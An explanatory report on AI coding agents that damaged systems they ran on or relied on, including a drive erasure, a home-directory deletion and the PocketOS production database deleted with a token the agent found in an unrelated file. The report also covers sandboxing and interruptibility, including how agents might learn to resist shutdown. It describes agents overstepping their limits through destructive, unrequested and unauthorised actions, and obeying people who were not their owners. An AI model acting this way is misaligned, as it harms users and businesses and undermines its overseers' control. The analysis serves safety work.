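Ash also disabled its own mail program. The accident began when a researcher who was not Ash's owner emailed it a secret, a fictional password. Ash later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was, and the researcher asked it to delete the email.

Ash had no tool for deleting messages. It suggested several alternatives, including a complete reset of its email account on the machine, which it called the "nuclear" option. The researcher approved the reset, then approved it again when Ash asked for confirmation. Ash then deleted its local mail setup and announced that the reset was complete.

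The email was stored on the servers of Proton, which provided the account. Ash's owner looked at the mailbox there and found the message still in it. Ash had destroyed a tool it depended on without deleting the message. Because it could no longer open its mailbox, it also couldn't check the result in its usual way. The owner had to reinstall the mail program, which had originally taken a long time to set up.

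This is one of the best documented accidents. There are chat logs from before and after the reset, and the owner observed the mailbox directly. The damage was limited because Ash could still use Discord and its shell. A mail program is a tool rather than part of the harness, and Ash depended on it for only some of its work.

### Deleted drives and a damaged server

In *CRITICAL BUG*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reports that the agent Antigravity erased the main drive of a Windows laptop on July 21, 2026. The user had asked it to stop downloading journals, delete the working folders from that session and start again. The agent later gave the command as `rmdir /s /q \`. `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, and `/q` skips the confirmation request. A lone backslash means the top folder of the current drive, so the command applied to the whole drive instead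 of the working folders.

Antigravity was running on the damaged laptop, but the agent did not stop immediately, perhaps because Windows normally refuses to delete the files of a running program. It examined a log of its command and wrote a long apology. It also advised the user to turn off the laptop as soon as possible, because further writing to the drive could make the deleted files impossible to recover.

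The user's first post described a total and irreversible loss that happened without any request for confirmation. In a later post, the user corrected this account, saying that they had recovered most of the files from cloud storage, that Antigravity often asked for permission, and that its steady performance had encouraged them to approve its requests. The user also had to update the motherboard's firmware, although deleting files from a drive does not normally damage firmware.

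The agent's apology is weak evidence of why it issued the command. A language model that sees a destructive command and its result can produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it is true. The command itself is more informative, because it would cause roughly the damage the user described.

In August 2026, a user of Anthropic's Claude Fable model reported losing everything on a development machine, in a post that Campbell (2026) shared as a screenshot. Claude had been building a sandbox and tested it by running `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and its contents without asking, on the user's home directory. The sandbox did not work, so the command deleted the user's actual files.

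According to the user, this happened on the machine where Claude was working. If Claude was running in Claude Code with its default settings, the command would also have deleted the saved record of its conversation. The screenshot includes terminal output that explains the mistake, but it is a secondhand copy of one person's account.

Claude's test could at least distinguish a working sandbox from a broken one, unlike Flux's comparison of its source code with that of its supposed twin. But deleting a temporary folder containing one worthless file would have provided the same information. Claude's experiment was harmless only if the sandbox worked, which is what it was trying to find out. AIXI could make a similar mistake with the anvil.

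It is less clear whether Codex ran on a server that it damaged. lasertiger reported in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that Codex also ran "random scripts" and that the incident cost more than $10,000. On most Linux systems, systemd runs as process 1 and starts the other services, so damaging it can prevent a server from starting properly.

The user was running Codex with the model gpt-6-sol on a Linux computer at Amazon Web Services, which rents out servers. That computer may have been the damaged server, but developers often use one machine to manage another. These details don't establish whether it was, which command caused the damage, or what Codex could see afterward.

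If the two machines were the same, the user had asked Codex to interrupt itself, because a reboot ends every running process. An agent should not refuse for that reason, since the user may have the authority to restart the server and can resume the session afterward. The reported harm came from damage to systemd and the containers, and a reboot does not require damaging either.

### Unknown, unused or hidden dependence

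An agent may damage a system it runs on because it does not know that it needs that system, because it knows but fails to use that knowledge, or because its interface hides the dependence or the damage. Some accidents have more than one of these causes, and others have none.

| Incident | Did the harness run on the affected machine? | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI ended its host | Yes | The agent did not apply a rule it had; the error message hid the damage |
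| Antigravity ended its editor | Yes | Not established |
| OpenAI's model tried to end nearly everything | Not established | The agent did not use general knowledge; the hung shell prevented inspection |
| Claude Code crashed in Docker | Yes | Possibly a hidden process group |
| Claude Code started too many processes | Yes | A faulty program gave the harness a false list |
| The AI Scientist relaunched its code | Yes | Not established |
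| Ash left scripts running | Yes | The agent could identify the problem but did not act on it |
| Doug and Mira's mail server failed | Not established | Probably a limit unknown to the agents |
| Ash reset its mail program | Yes | The agent recognized the danger but misjudged the effect |
| Antigravity erased a drive | Yes | The command contained an error |
| Claude deleted a home directory | Yes, according to the user | The agent relied on an untested sandbox |
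| Codex damaged a server | Not established | Not established |

In the Copilot accident, the agent had a relevant rule before it issued the command, so ignorance alone does not explain the first mistake. The vague message afterward made the result harder to learn from, which may explain why the agent repeated the mistake. A clearer message could have prevented the second accident.

Ash's mail reset does not fit neatly into any of the three explanations. Ash had considered the danger before acting, since it called the option "nuclear" and asked for confirmation. But it wrongly expected that deleting the local setup would remove an email on a remote server.

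The erasure of the Windows drive may have had little to do with what the agent knew about itself. Its task was to delete a few folders, but its command deleted far more. It could have made the same error even if it had known which drive held its harness. Teaching an agent about its dependencies helps only if the agent also checks that its commands will do what it intends.

Pure ignorance is the hardest cause to establish. The AI Scientist may not have been able to predict that its code would keep multiplying, or it may never have considered whether it would. An agent's explanation after an accident cannot settle this, so evidence from before the action is more useful. Copilot's rule and Ash's description of the "nuclear" option show that each agent had some warning, but most of the user reports contain no such evidence.

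### Why the reports cannot give a rate

To calculate how often agents damage what they run on, a researcher would need the number of accidents and the number of opportunities for one:

accident rate = number of accidents ÷ number of sessions

Public reports provide neither number. They include only accidents that somebody noticed, recognized as the agent's doing and decided to describe. Suppose two harnesses have the following records:

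| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Accidents | 100 | 50 |
| Share of accidents that users report | 10% | 4% |
| Public reports | 10 | 2 |
| True accident rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Harness B is five times as likely as Harness A to have an accident in a given session, even though A has five times as many reports. An increase in reports over time is equally hard to interpret, because more people may be using agents or more users may know where to report problems.

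Some accidents are also more likely than others to be reported. A user who loses an entire drive has a strong reason to post about it. If an agent shuts down its own harness, the user may take it for an ordinary crash and restart the program without looking for the cause. Public reports therefore probably overrepresent large deletions relative to brief crashes that agents cause themselves.

On March 6 and 7, 2026, three people in one discussion thread described serious data loss after using Codex on Windows. One lost about 370 gigabytes and another about 700. A common fault in the software might explain the cluster, but people with the same problem also search for one another, so similar cases collect in one thread. There is no way to tell from the thread how many other people used Codex on those days without losing anything.

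Some incidents also appear in more than one source, so counting each page as a separate incident would count some of them twice. OpenAI's near miss appears in the company's own post and in a developer's article about it, Campbell's post repeats another user's report, and SynapseAI's page summarizes a report from GitHub.

Better records can still come from an unrepresentative sample. In *Agents of Chaos*, researchers deliberately tried to make their agents fail. OpenAI found its near miss while replaying situations in which its model had misbehaved, so even an exact failure rate from that test would not describe ordinary use.

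The developer of a harness could better estimate how often agents damage what they run on by counting, across all sessions, how often the harness stopped within a few seconds of a command to end processes. The developer would then have to separate accidents from deliberate shutdowns and from crashes with other causes. The count would also miss damage that leaves the harness running, such as Ash's mail reset.

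## Mistakes about which systems an agent may change

An agent can keep its own harness running and still destroy something that other people need. To avoid this, it has to distinguish what it can change (its reach) from what it needs to change to do what the user asked (its task) and what it may change (its authority). Reach covers everything inside the control boundary.

Suppose a coding agent must correct a misspelled name on a company's website. The name appears on the home page and in a template that another team maintains. The developer has told the agent it may edit any page of the site but should leave other teams' files alone. The agent's account can also open the company's payroll file.

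| Item | Within reach? | Part of the task? | Within authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contact page | Yes | No | Yes |
| Other team's template | Yes | Yes | No |
| Payroll file | Yes | No | No |

The agent should change only the home page. It has permission to rewrite the contact page, but nobody asked it to. The task does require a change to the template, so the agent should ask the other team to make it.

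An agent could not fill in the last two columns from a self-model alone, even a complete one. It could know every process it runs on, how much memory it has left and which commands would stop its harness, and still not know who maintains the template. People decide an agent's task and authority, so the agent has to learn them from people or from records people keep.

### How PocketOS lost its database

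PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The AI Incident Database gives April 24, 2026, as the date on which a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The agent was Cursor's, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*:

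1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing changes.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details that one part of a system uses to connect to another.
3. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
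4. It looked for an API token, a kind of password that a program sends with its commands, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web addresses.
5. It sent Railway one command, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID. Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the production database, and deleting the volume also deleted the backups. The operation took about nine seconds. In Crane's account, a single command removed both the database and the backups. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) instead describes the agent as deleting the database and then the backups "for good measure", which suggests two decisions.

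The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had records of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old, so he spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data. It recovered the data soon afterward, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete.

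### The agent's assumptions and Railway's design

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. Like the other after-the-fact explanations, this is weak evidence, but it fits the task, since deleting live customer data would not have helped repair staging.

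In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab argues that agents often fail to understand the difference between production and staging. If the agent's explanation is accurate, its mistake was narrower, because it relied on that difference but wrongly assumed that the volume belonged only to staging.

Railway's documentation page *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is the volume in one environment, such as staging. The page gives a command for changing an instance's settings, but its delete command applies to the volume and permanently removes all the data. An agent that had read this would have had a reason to check which environments used the volume.

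Even a well-founded guess would not have justified the command. If the agent had been 95 percent sure that the volume belonged only to staging, and a mistake would shut down the business for 30 hours, the expected cost of guessing was:

0.05 × 30 hours = 1.5 hours of lost service

Asking Crane might have taken a few minutes.

The agent also acted as if finding a token gave it permission to use that token. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, so using it to delete storage would have exceeded the agent's authority even if the volume had held only test data.

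The agent admitted breaking a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user requested them. `volumeDelete` is not a command in git, a program that tracks changes to code, so the rule's wording did not cover the deletion, though its purpose clearly did. The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, which applied directly.

Three features of Railway's service turned these mistakes into the loss of a live database:

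- The token gave access to everything in the account.
- The command took effect at once, although people who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds.
- Deleting the volume also made its backups unavailable.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to commands from programs, and it now delays the deletion of backups as well.

### Who was to blame

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, including the way Railway stored backups. He wrote that Cursor's advertised protection against destructive commands did not work, and that every Railway token had unlimited powers. He also argued that safety rules in a prompt are only advice to the model, so companies have to enforce limits elsewhere.

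Abdelwahab disputes the point about tokens. Railway already offered tokens that worked for only one workspace or one project, and a project token could be limited to a single environment. Crane's token had the widest access available, though Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

Crane and Abdelwahab are both partly right. Crane wanted tokens that limit which operations a program can perform, such as one that can change web addresses but not delete storage. The narrower tokens that Abdelwahab lists mainly limit where a program can act. A token limited to the PocketOS project might still have let the agent delete the volume, but one limited to staging might have stopped it.

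Crane and Abdelwahab also disagreed about the backups. Crane, writing before the recovery, said that they had been deleted along with the volume. Abdelwahab said that the command made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

Sarah Bedell of Railway put more of the blame on the customer's side. She told Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions. She said much of the delay in recovering the data occurred because a support engineer thought somebody was already working on the request. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticized both Railway for its all-powerful tokens and Crane for storing one with his code. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when Railway recovered the data.

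Crane called the accident "inevitable", which is an overstatement. One command did so much damage because of Railway's design, but that design didn't make the agent search an unrelated file for a token when it could have asked for help.

### A laptop agent that broke a desktop

The limits of the agent's authority are less clear in a 2024 accident involving Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. He had written a simple harness that let Anthropic's Claude run shell commands on his laptop. He wanted to log in to his desktop computer over SSH, a system for controlling one computer from another, but did not know the desktop's network address. According to his post, quoted in Neowin's *Rogue AI goes Admin-mode, installs updates*, he asked the agent whether it could connect, under his username, to the computer on his network that was open to SSH.

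Shlegeris then walked away and forgot about the agent. It scanned the network, found the desktop and logged in. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Don't Pipe an LLM Raw into /bin/bash*, the agent needed no password because the laptop held the right keys, and Shlegeris's account gave it administrator rights on the desktop.

The agent went on to examine the desktop and install updates, including a new kernel. When the desktop did not switch to the new kernel, the agent edited the settings of the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. Shlegeris came back after ten minutes, saw what it had done and let it continue because he was amused. The desktop would no longer boot after the agent restarted it, although Shlegeris expected to be able to repair it.

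The agent's host, the laptop running its harness, kept working, and the agent lost only its connection to the desktop. That connection was more like a tool in a robot's hand than a part of its body. The agent could not have learned to leave the bootloader alone from even a perfect model of the laptop, the harness and the process tree.

The updates were outside the task. Shlegeris said he had expected the agent to find the desktop "then stop". Neowin describes software updates as part of the original assignment, which contradicts the request it quotes.

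It is less clear that the agent exceeded its authority. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *AI Agent Promotes Itself To Sysadmin, Trashes Boot Sequence* quotes standing instructions that allowed the agent to install software without asking and told it to continue without the user's help where possible. The reader adds that when the agent logged in, the desktop displayed a notice that 227 updates were available.

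If those quotations are accurate, the agent had general permission to install software, though Shlegeris may have had only the laptop in mind. That permission does not obviously cover editing a bootloader, but Shlegeris saw the agent at work and chose not to stop it. He blamed his own recklessness and said that telling the agent to stop after finishing the task would have prevented the problem. That instruction would have limited the agent's task without changing its authority.

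### The missing Swedish television season

A deletion reported in October 2026 may not have been an AI agent's mistake. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a claim by unnamed sources of the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that an agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* from a production company's server. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical breakdown. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and attributed the deletion to human error, with no AI involved, and the loss of the edit to a failed backup. The raw footage survived.

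Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that nobody has reported what the alleged agent was doing on the server. Even if the sources were right, readers can't compare its actions with its task or authority without that information.

### Are these just permission errors?

A skeptic could say that these accidents have nothing to do with an agent's boundaries, because a company gave a program too much access and the program used it. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's system treated the agent's command like one from any other program, so an ordinary script with the same token could have deleted the same volume. Railway's fix required no change to the agent.

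This objection is right that the agent's body and dependencies played no part in the PocketOS or Shlegeris accidents. But excessive permissions explain only why a command worked. Unlike an ordinary script, which deletes what its programmer told it to delete, the PocketOS agent chose the volume on its own, apparently because it was wrong about what the volume belonged to.

One way to test the objection is to imagine that each agent had correct labels for the things it could change. "Mine" would mean that the agent created the item for its task or received it for its own use. "Shared" would mean that other people or systems also relied on the item. "Someone else's" would mean that nobody had given the item to the agent for this purpose.

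Chandler describes an accident in which the label "mine" matters more. Alexey Grigorev, who founded the online course provider DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to build a new website on infrastructure shared with the company's course platform. The agent created duplicates by mistake, tried to delete them, and deleted the platform's production database as well. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours.

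| What the agent changed or used | Correct label | Would the label have prevented the damage? |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS's volume | Shared | Probably, if the agent meant to delete only test data |
| PocketOS's token | Someone else's | Yes, if the agent had respected it |
| DataTalks.Club's database | Shared | Probably, if the agent meant to delete only its duplicates |
| Shlegeris's desktop | Someone else's | Doubtful, because he had sent the agent there and may have allowed it to install software |

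The DataTalks.Club accident comes closest to a failure of self-other distinction, because the agent had to distinguish what it had created from what was already there. The objection therefore fails for this case, although Grigorev's response gives it some support, because he added backups, restore tests and protection against deletion, none of which changed the agent.

The PocketOS labels concern ownership and shared use, which an agent could learn without knowing anything about its own processes. The agent in the Shlegeris case needed to know when its task was over, which it could not have learned from any label on the desktop.

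Labels also don't settle whose instructions an agent should follow. *Agents of Chaos* lists agents' compliance with non-owners among its main findings. When Ash reset its mail program at a non-owner's request, labeling the program "mine" would have been correct but would not have prevented the reset.

Using the label "mine" for both an agent's body and the things it has created can make accidents more likely. An agent that ended every process labeled "mine" would stop its harness along with its test server.

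## What an agent must know about itself to act safely

Most actions require an agent to know only a few facts, so a complete self-model is too much to require. Before ending a process, for example, an agent needs to know which processes its command will end and whether it depends on any of them to run. It does not need to know how developers trained its model or how fast its processor is.

### Five requirements

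Five kinds of knowledge could help prevent accidents like those described so far. The table applies them to the robot arm that works beside a second arm and to the coding agent on a developer's laptop.

| The agent should know | Robot arm | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| What its action will touch | Everything in the path of its elbow, hand and screwdriver | Every process or file that its command selects |
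| What it depends on | Its power cable | Its harness and conversation record |
| What others depend on | The second arm's power cable | The customer database |
| Its resource limits | How much its motors can lift in this posture | How much memory its container allows |
| When its self-model is out of date | Whether it still holds the screwdriver | Whether a saved PID still belongs to the test server |

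The first three combine into one test. If *T* is the set of things an action will change, *D* is what the agent needs and *O* is what others need, the agent can act without asking when:

*T* ∩ (*D* ∪ *O*) = ∅

That is, the action changes nothing that the agent or anyone else needs. To check this, the agent only has to examine the items in *T*, which are usually few. It does not have to list all its dependencies, which would eventually include the power grid. If there is an overlap, the agent should ask before acting rather than refuse outright, because a user may have the authority to restart the computer the agent runs on.

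A robot can work out *T* by running the planned movement through a self-model of its whole body. A coding agent cannot always work out *T* from the text of a command, because a script can choose its targets while it runs.

*Shall We Approve?* (2026) deals with this by running the command before anyone approves it. The system saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there and records the effects. The container stays as it is if the approver accepts them; otherwise, the system deletes it and starts a new one from the snapshot. The container has no network access, but the system reports each attempted connection and the files the program read before each attempt. The trial run would have shown the PocketOS agent's request as an attempt to contact Railway, but it could not have shown that the volume held the production database, because that information was on Railway's servers.

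Resource limits are hard to respect even for an agent that knows them. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured memory use while Claude Code worked on software tasks, in 144 runs with two models. The harness needed a steady amount of about 185 megabytes, but the commands it ran caused sudden bursts. In the most extreme run, memory use averaged 264 megabytes and peaked at 4,060. Bursts lasted only a second or two, so an agent that checked its memory use just before one would have seen nothing unusual.

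The agent can do better by considering what it is about to run. Git commands raised memory use by about 14 megabytes on average. With one of the models, the heaviest 5 percent of software tests raised it by more than 500 megabytes.

A robot's limits also depend on the action. To hold a 2-kilogram box half a meter from its shoulder, an arm needs about 10 newton-meters of torque, plus what it needs to support its own weight. At a quarter of a meter, holding the box takes half as much torque. The robot therefore needs an accurate model of its shape to know what it can lift.

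Each of these facts can go out of date. A robot can watch for prediction errors, although it may not be able to tell whether its body or the world has changed. A coding agent can recheck a fact just before relying on it, but it has to recognize that something may have changed. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six language models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions.

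### A check before ending a process

The process tree from the Copilot example contained an unrelated server (388), the harness (400), the agent's shell (412) and the test server (431). All except the shell were called "node". Suppose the agent wants to stop the test server and is about to end every node process. It should first make the following check:

1. **List the processes that the command matches.** These are 388, 400 and 431.
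2. **List the shell and its ancestors.** The shell is 412, its parent is 400, and the parent of 400 is the user's terminal. The chain continues up to process 1.
3. **Compare the lists.** Process 400 is on both, so the agent should not run the command.
4. **Name a single process.** The agent looks up which process occupies the test server's port, confirms that 431 descends from its own shell, and ends only 431.

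In the notation above, the matching processes are *T*, and the shell and its ancestors are a rough substitute for *D*:

{388, 400, 431} ∩ {412, 400, terminal, …, 1} = {400}

The overlap would be the same for the command that Copilot's agent used, which matched only recent processes.

A harness could run this check automatically, so the model would not have to remember to. But the harness would have to predict which processes an arbitrary script will try to end. It would be simpler to block general commands for ending processes and give the agent a tool that accepts one PID at a time.

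An agent needs to know about more than the ancestors of its shell. Suppose the harness saves its conversations in a database, process 350, which started when the laptop did and is not an ancestor of the shell. If the agent decides to end every database process, its list of processes to end will not overlap with its list of ancestors, and the harness will lose its database. The agent could also list the programs to which the harness has open connections. That would reveal the database only if the harness were connected to it at that moment, and the harness might connect only when saving.

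The check has other gaps. If the harness had a different name, the command would match only 388 and 431. With no overlap, the agent would stop somebody else's server along with its own, which is why the fourth step matters. The list of ancestors might also skip the harness if a short-lived program started the shell and then exited, because Linux would have given the shell a new parent. Finally, Linux could give PID 431 to another program between the check and the command. The agent can reduce this risk by confirming the process's start time as well as its PID.

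### When a check is worth the time

Suppose a command has a 1 percent chance of stopping the harness, and recovery would take 60 minutes. The average loss is:

0.01 × 60 minutes = 0.6 minutes = 36 seconds

A two-second check that always catches the problem saves 34 seconds on average. If it caught the problem only half the time, it would still save 16 seconds. A perfect check breaks even at a risk of 2 ÷ 3,600, or one in 1,800.

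If only one command in 100 ends processes and the others carry no such risk, checking all 100 takes 200 seconds to avoid an average loss of 36 seconds. The agent should therefore run this check only before commands that end processes.

Asking a person takes more time. If each question takes two minutes of the user's time, asking about a 1 percent risk is worthwhile only if the accident would waste at least 200 minutes. Frequent questions can also lead people to approve requests carelessly, as the owner of the erased Windows laptop acknowledged doing with Antigravity.

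These averages make sense for losses that the user can recover from and has agreed to risk. They are a poor guide when the agent might destroy the only copy of a company's records or harm customers who never chose to use it.

### The case for outside limits

An engineer could object that the agent should not need any of this knowledge. If its commands cannot reach the harness, it cannot stop the harness by mistake, whatever it knows. *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung* takes this view and recommends that each agent run under its own user identity, see as few processes as possible, and lack CAP_KILL, the Linux privilege to end other users' processes. When something hangs, the agent would ask a separate supervisor program to restart the one job the agent owns.

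Each common limit prevents one kind of accident and leaves others possible:

| Limit | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user identity | The harness runs as a different user, so the system rejects the agent's attempt to end it | The agent ends the wrong process of its own |
| Process namespace | The agent's shell sees only the processes in its own container | The agent damages something through a shared file or the network |
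| Memory limit | The kernel slows or ends an oversized job before it uses up the harness's memory | The job fails, or fills a disk instead |
| Narrow credentials | A password works only for certain operations or systems | The agent makes a mistake that the password allows |
| Snapshot | The system restores an earlier state | The agent has already sent an email |
| Supervised restart | The supervisor restarts one named job | The agent names the wrong job |

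Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how the company adopted several of these limits in a service that runs agents for customers. At first, the harness, the shell and the session record shared one container, so the service lost the session if the container failed. Engineers often could not find the cause of a failure, because a bug in the harness, a network fault and a failed container all looked the same from outside.

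Anthropic then moved the harness and the record out of the container. If the container fails, the harness reports an error to the model, which can request a new container. If the harness crashes, another harness reads the record and continues from the last event. An agent that ended every process it could reach would therefore lose its tools temporarily and receive an error message, whereas someone had to ask Copilot's agent whether it was still there. The median wait for a session's first output also fell by about 60 percent, because the model no longer had to wait for a container to start. Anthropic does not report how many accidents occurred before and after the change, so the effect on safety is unmeasured.

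The company also keeps credentials out of the container. For many tools, a separate program adds the password to each request, so the code the agent runs never has access to it. Anthropic doesn't think limiting what a password allows is enough, because that relies on a guess about what an increasingly capable model cannot do with limited access. If nobody had left a token in a file, an agent in this system could not pick one up there, as the PocketOS agent did. But it could still send a harmful request through a tool it was allowed to use.

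### How well memory limits and snapshots work

A fixed memory limit works poorly for coding agents. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a limit high enough for the largest burst in memory use wastes more than 90 percent of the memory set aside. With a limit near the average, the kernel kills processes during ordinary work. If the harness is one of them, the agent may lose its whole conversation.

An alternative system gives each command its own memory limit within the container, and slows or freezes a command before ending it. The agent can also declare in advance that a command will need a lot of memory. If the system still has to end the command, it reports how much memory the command used and suggests a smaller job. A limit imposed from outside the agent therefore works better if the agent can predict its own needs.

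In a test, three workloads together needed about 1,233 megabytes of memory but had only 1,100. The kernel ended one of them without the new controls, but all three finished with the controls on, and the most important one took 2.8 percent longer. The test replayed recorded memory use, so it did not show whether a live agent would predict its needs correctly or use the feedback well.

Snapshots can have low overhead as well. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that saves an agent's files and running processes and can return to any saved point. The system added 1 to 3 percent to completion time on system administration, software configuration and database tasks.

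The system can also reverse some changes on remote services. Before the agent alters a database, the system saves the original rows so it can restore them. It rejects any request it does not know how to reverse. The prototype supports only database commands, and it assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

Restoring a computer from a snapshot can leave the agent with outdated information about it. If the agent created a file after the snapshot, the file is gone, but the agent's conversation still describes it. Guo and colleagues keep the conversation and add a note about what the system restored and what went wrong last time. The agent can then learn from a failure that it would otherwise not have survived, which AIXI could not do with the anvil. In a Mario game, an agent that could return to an earlier point after its character died scored 15 times as much as one that could not,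 though part of the gain came from taking snapshots, which altered the game's timing.

Somebody also has to notice that a command was a mistake. The prototype in Yan (2025), *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, restores files only when a command reports an error. It blocks some commands it recognizes as destructive, but if another command deletes the wrong folder and reports success, the prototype discards the snapshot needed to restore it. In Yan's test, copying a 250-megabyte project increased the time for one installation from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. Yan gives the overhead as 14.5 percent, but these figures work out to 39 percent.

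*NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that turns plain-language requests into commands, would keep commands reversible for as long as possible, because a user may not notice an error until many commands later. *Cordon* (2026) holds back the effects of a series of steps until the system has examined them together. It reports better containment and recovery with this delay than without it. Neither approach can retrieve an email after it has been sent.

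### What outside limits leave to the agent

Suppose an agent has its own user account, container and narrow credentials, and has started two test servers. The user is showing one of them to a client. The agent's restrictions don't prevent it from shutting down either server, and a snapshot could restore the server but not the interrupted meeting. So the agent has to know which server someone else is using before it shuts one down.

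The people who set the limits also need to know what the agent depends on. If an engineer leaves the harness's database inside the agent's container, separating the harness will not protect the conversations stored in it. Outside limits make an engineer, rather than the agent, responsible for knowing these dependencies. That is usually an improvement, because the engineer can get it right once, while the agent would have to remember them before every command.

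Robots have similar protections, such as fences, emergency stops and limits on motor force. These also rely on a correct description of the robot. A program that keeps the hand 10 centimeters from a wall will not protect the wall from a 20-centimeter screwdriver unless the robot or a person updates the program to account for the tool.

The objection is therefore right about the harness. If developers can put the harness out of a coding agent's reach, the agent should not have to remember a rule to avoid stopping itself. But the objection is wrong about choices among the things the agent must be able to change to do its work.

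### Could this knowledge help an agent resist shutdown?

The opposite objection is that an agent could know too much. The ancestor check lists the processes that keep the agent running, and an agent trying to avoid shutdown could use that list to decide what to protect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that a sufficiently capable agent may resist or get around a shutdown to preserve its goals. Researchers have reported that some language models interfere with shutdown in tests.

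Knowing what would stop an agent is different from wanting to prevent it. In a simple model of decision-making, an agent scores each action, *a*, as follows:

score(*a*) = Σ *P*(outcome | *a*) × value(outcome)

What an agent knows about what it depends on affects *P*, the probability it assigns to each outcome, while a preference for survival affects the value it places on each one. Two agents can agree that ending process 400 will stop them, but only one of them may count this as a loss.

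Even an agent whose values leave out survival may learn to avoid interruptions. If it earns rewards for finishing tasks, it will usually earn less when somebody stops it. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) states the goal as a rule that an agent must not learn from being interrupted to avoid future interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot. It earns 0.6 for each step it spends sorting boxes indoors and 1 for each step it spends carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half of the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and takes it indoors. Suppose that each future reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before it, that going outside takes one step and earns nothing, and that every step outdoors has an even chance of interruption:

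| | Always sort indoors | Keep going outside |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody interrupts the robot | 6 | 9 |
| If the robot counts the interruptions | 6 | 3.1 |

The robot's owner wants it to carry boxes whenever the weather is dry. A robot that learns from the second row will always stay indoors. It would have a reason to disable the shutdown button if it could, because it could then earn 9 instead of 6.

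Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy rather than as an event in its environment:

actual policy = *θI* × interruption policy + (1 − *θI*) × robot's own policy

Here *I* is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and *θ* is a cap that is low enough at first for the robot to explore and then rises toward 1. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again.

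Some standard learning programs already have this property. Q-learning estimates the value of an action from the reward, *r*, plus the value of the best action available next, discounted by *γ*. A similar program, Sarsa, uses the action that actually comes next:

Q-learning: *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)  Sarsa: *r* + *γ* *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

When somebody stops the robot outdoors, Sarsa uses stopping as the next action and lowers its estimate of the value of going outside. Q-learning still uses carrying a box, because that was the best action available. Orseau and Armstrong corrected Sarsa by making it use an action the robot's own policy would have chosen.

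Their proofs for these two programs require a finite environment that the agent keeps exploring. They also proved a weaker result for an ideal agent in any computable environment that involves no chance. They left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safe in the same way. Developers often use such methods to train language models, so the results do not show that a coding agent will accept a shutdown.

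### Preparing for a shutdown without resisting it

A safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will stop it again, so it has no reason to resist being stopped or to prepare for it. This is a drawback for an agent that is supposed to know its dependencies. A coding agent that behaved this way would not save its work before a planned restart. Orseau and Armstrong noticed this problem with scheduled interruptions, where an agent should limit the disruption without trying to prevent the interruption, and thought it might need a completely different solution.

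One practical substitute is a rule about what the agent may do with its knowledge. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system for generating safety tests, includes scenarios in which a person tells an agent to stop a nearly finished job, such as a drone inspection or a warehouse delivery. The agent may pause, cancel the remaining steps, save its progress and report on the state of the work. It may not carry out queued steps, or resume without permission.

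Under such a rule, if a user schedules the laptop to restart at 2 a.m., the coding agent may use what it knows about its harness to save its notes and list the unfinished work. It must not cancel the restart or start a copy of itself on another machine.

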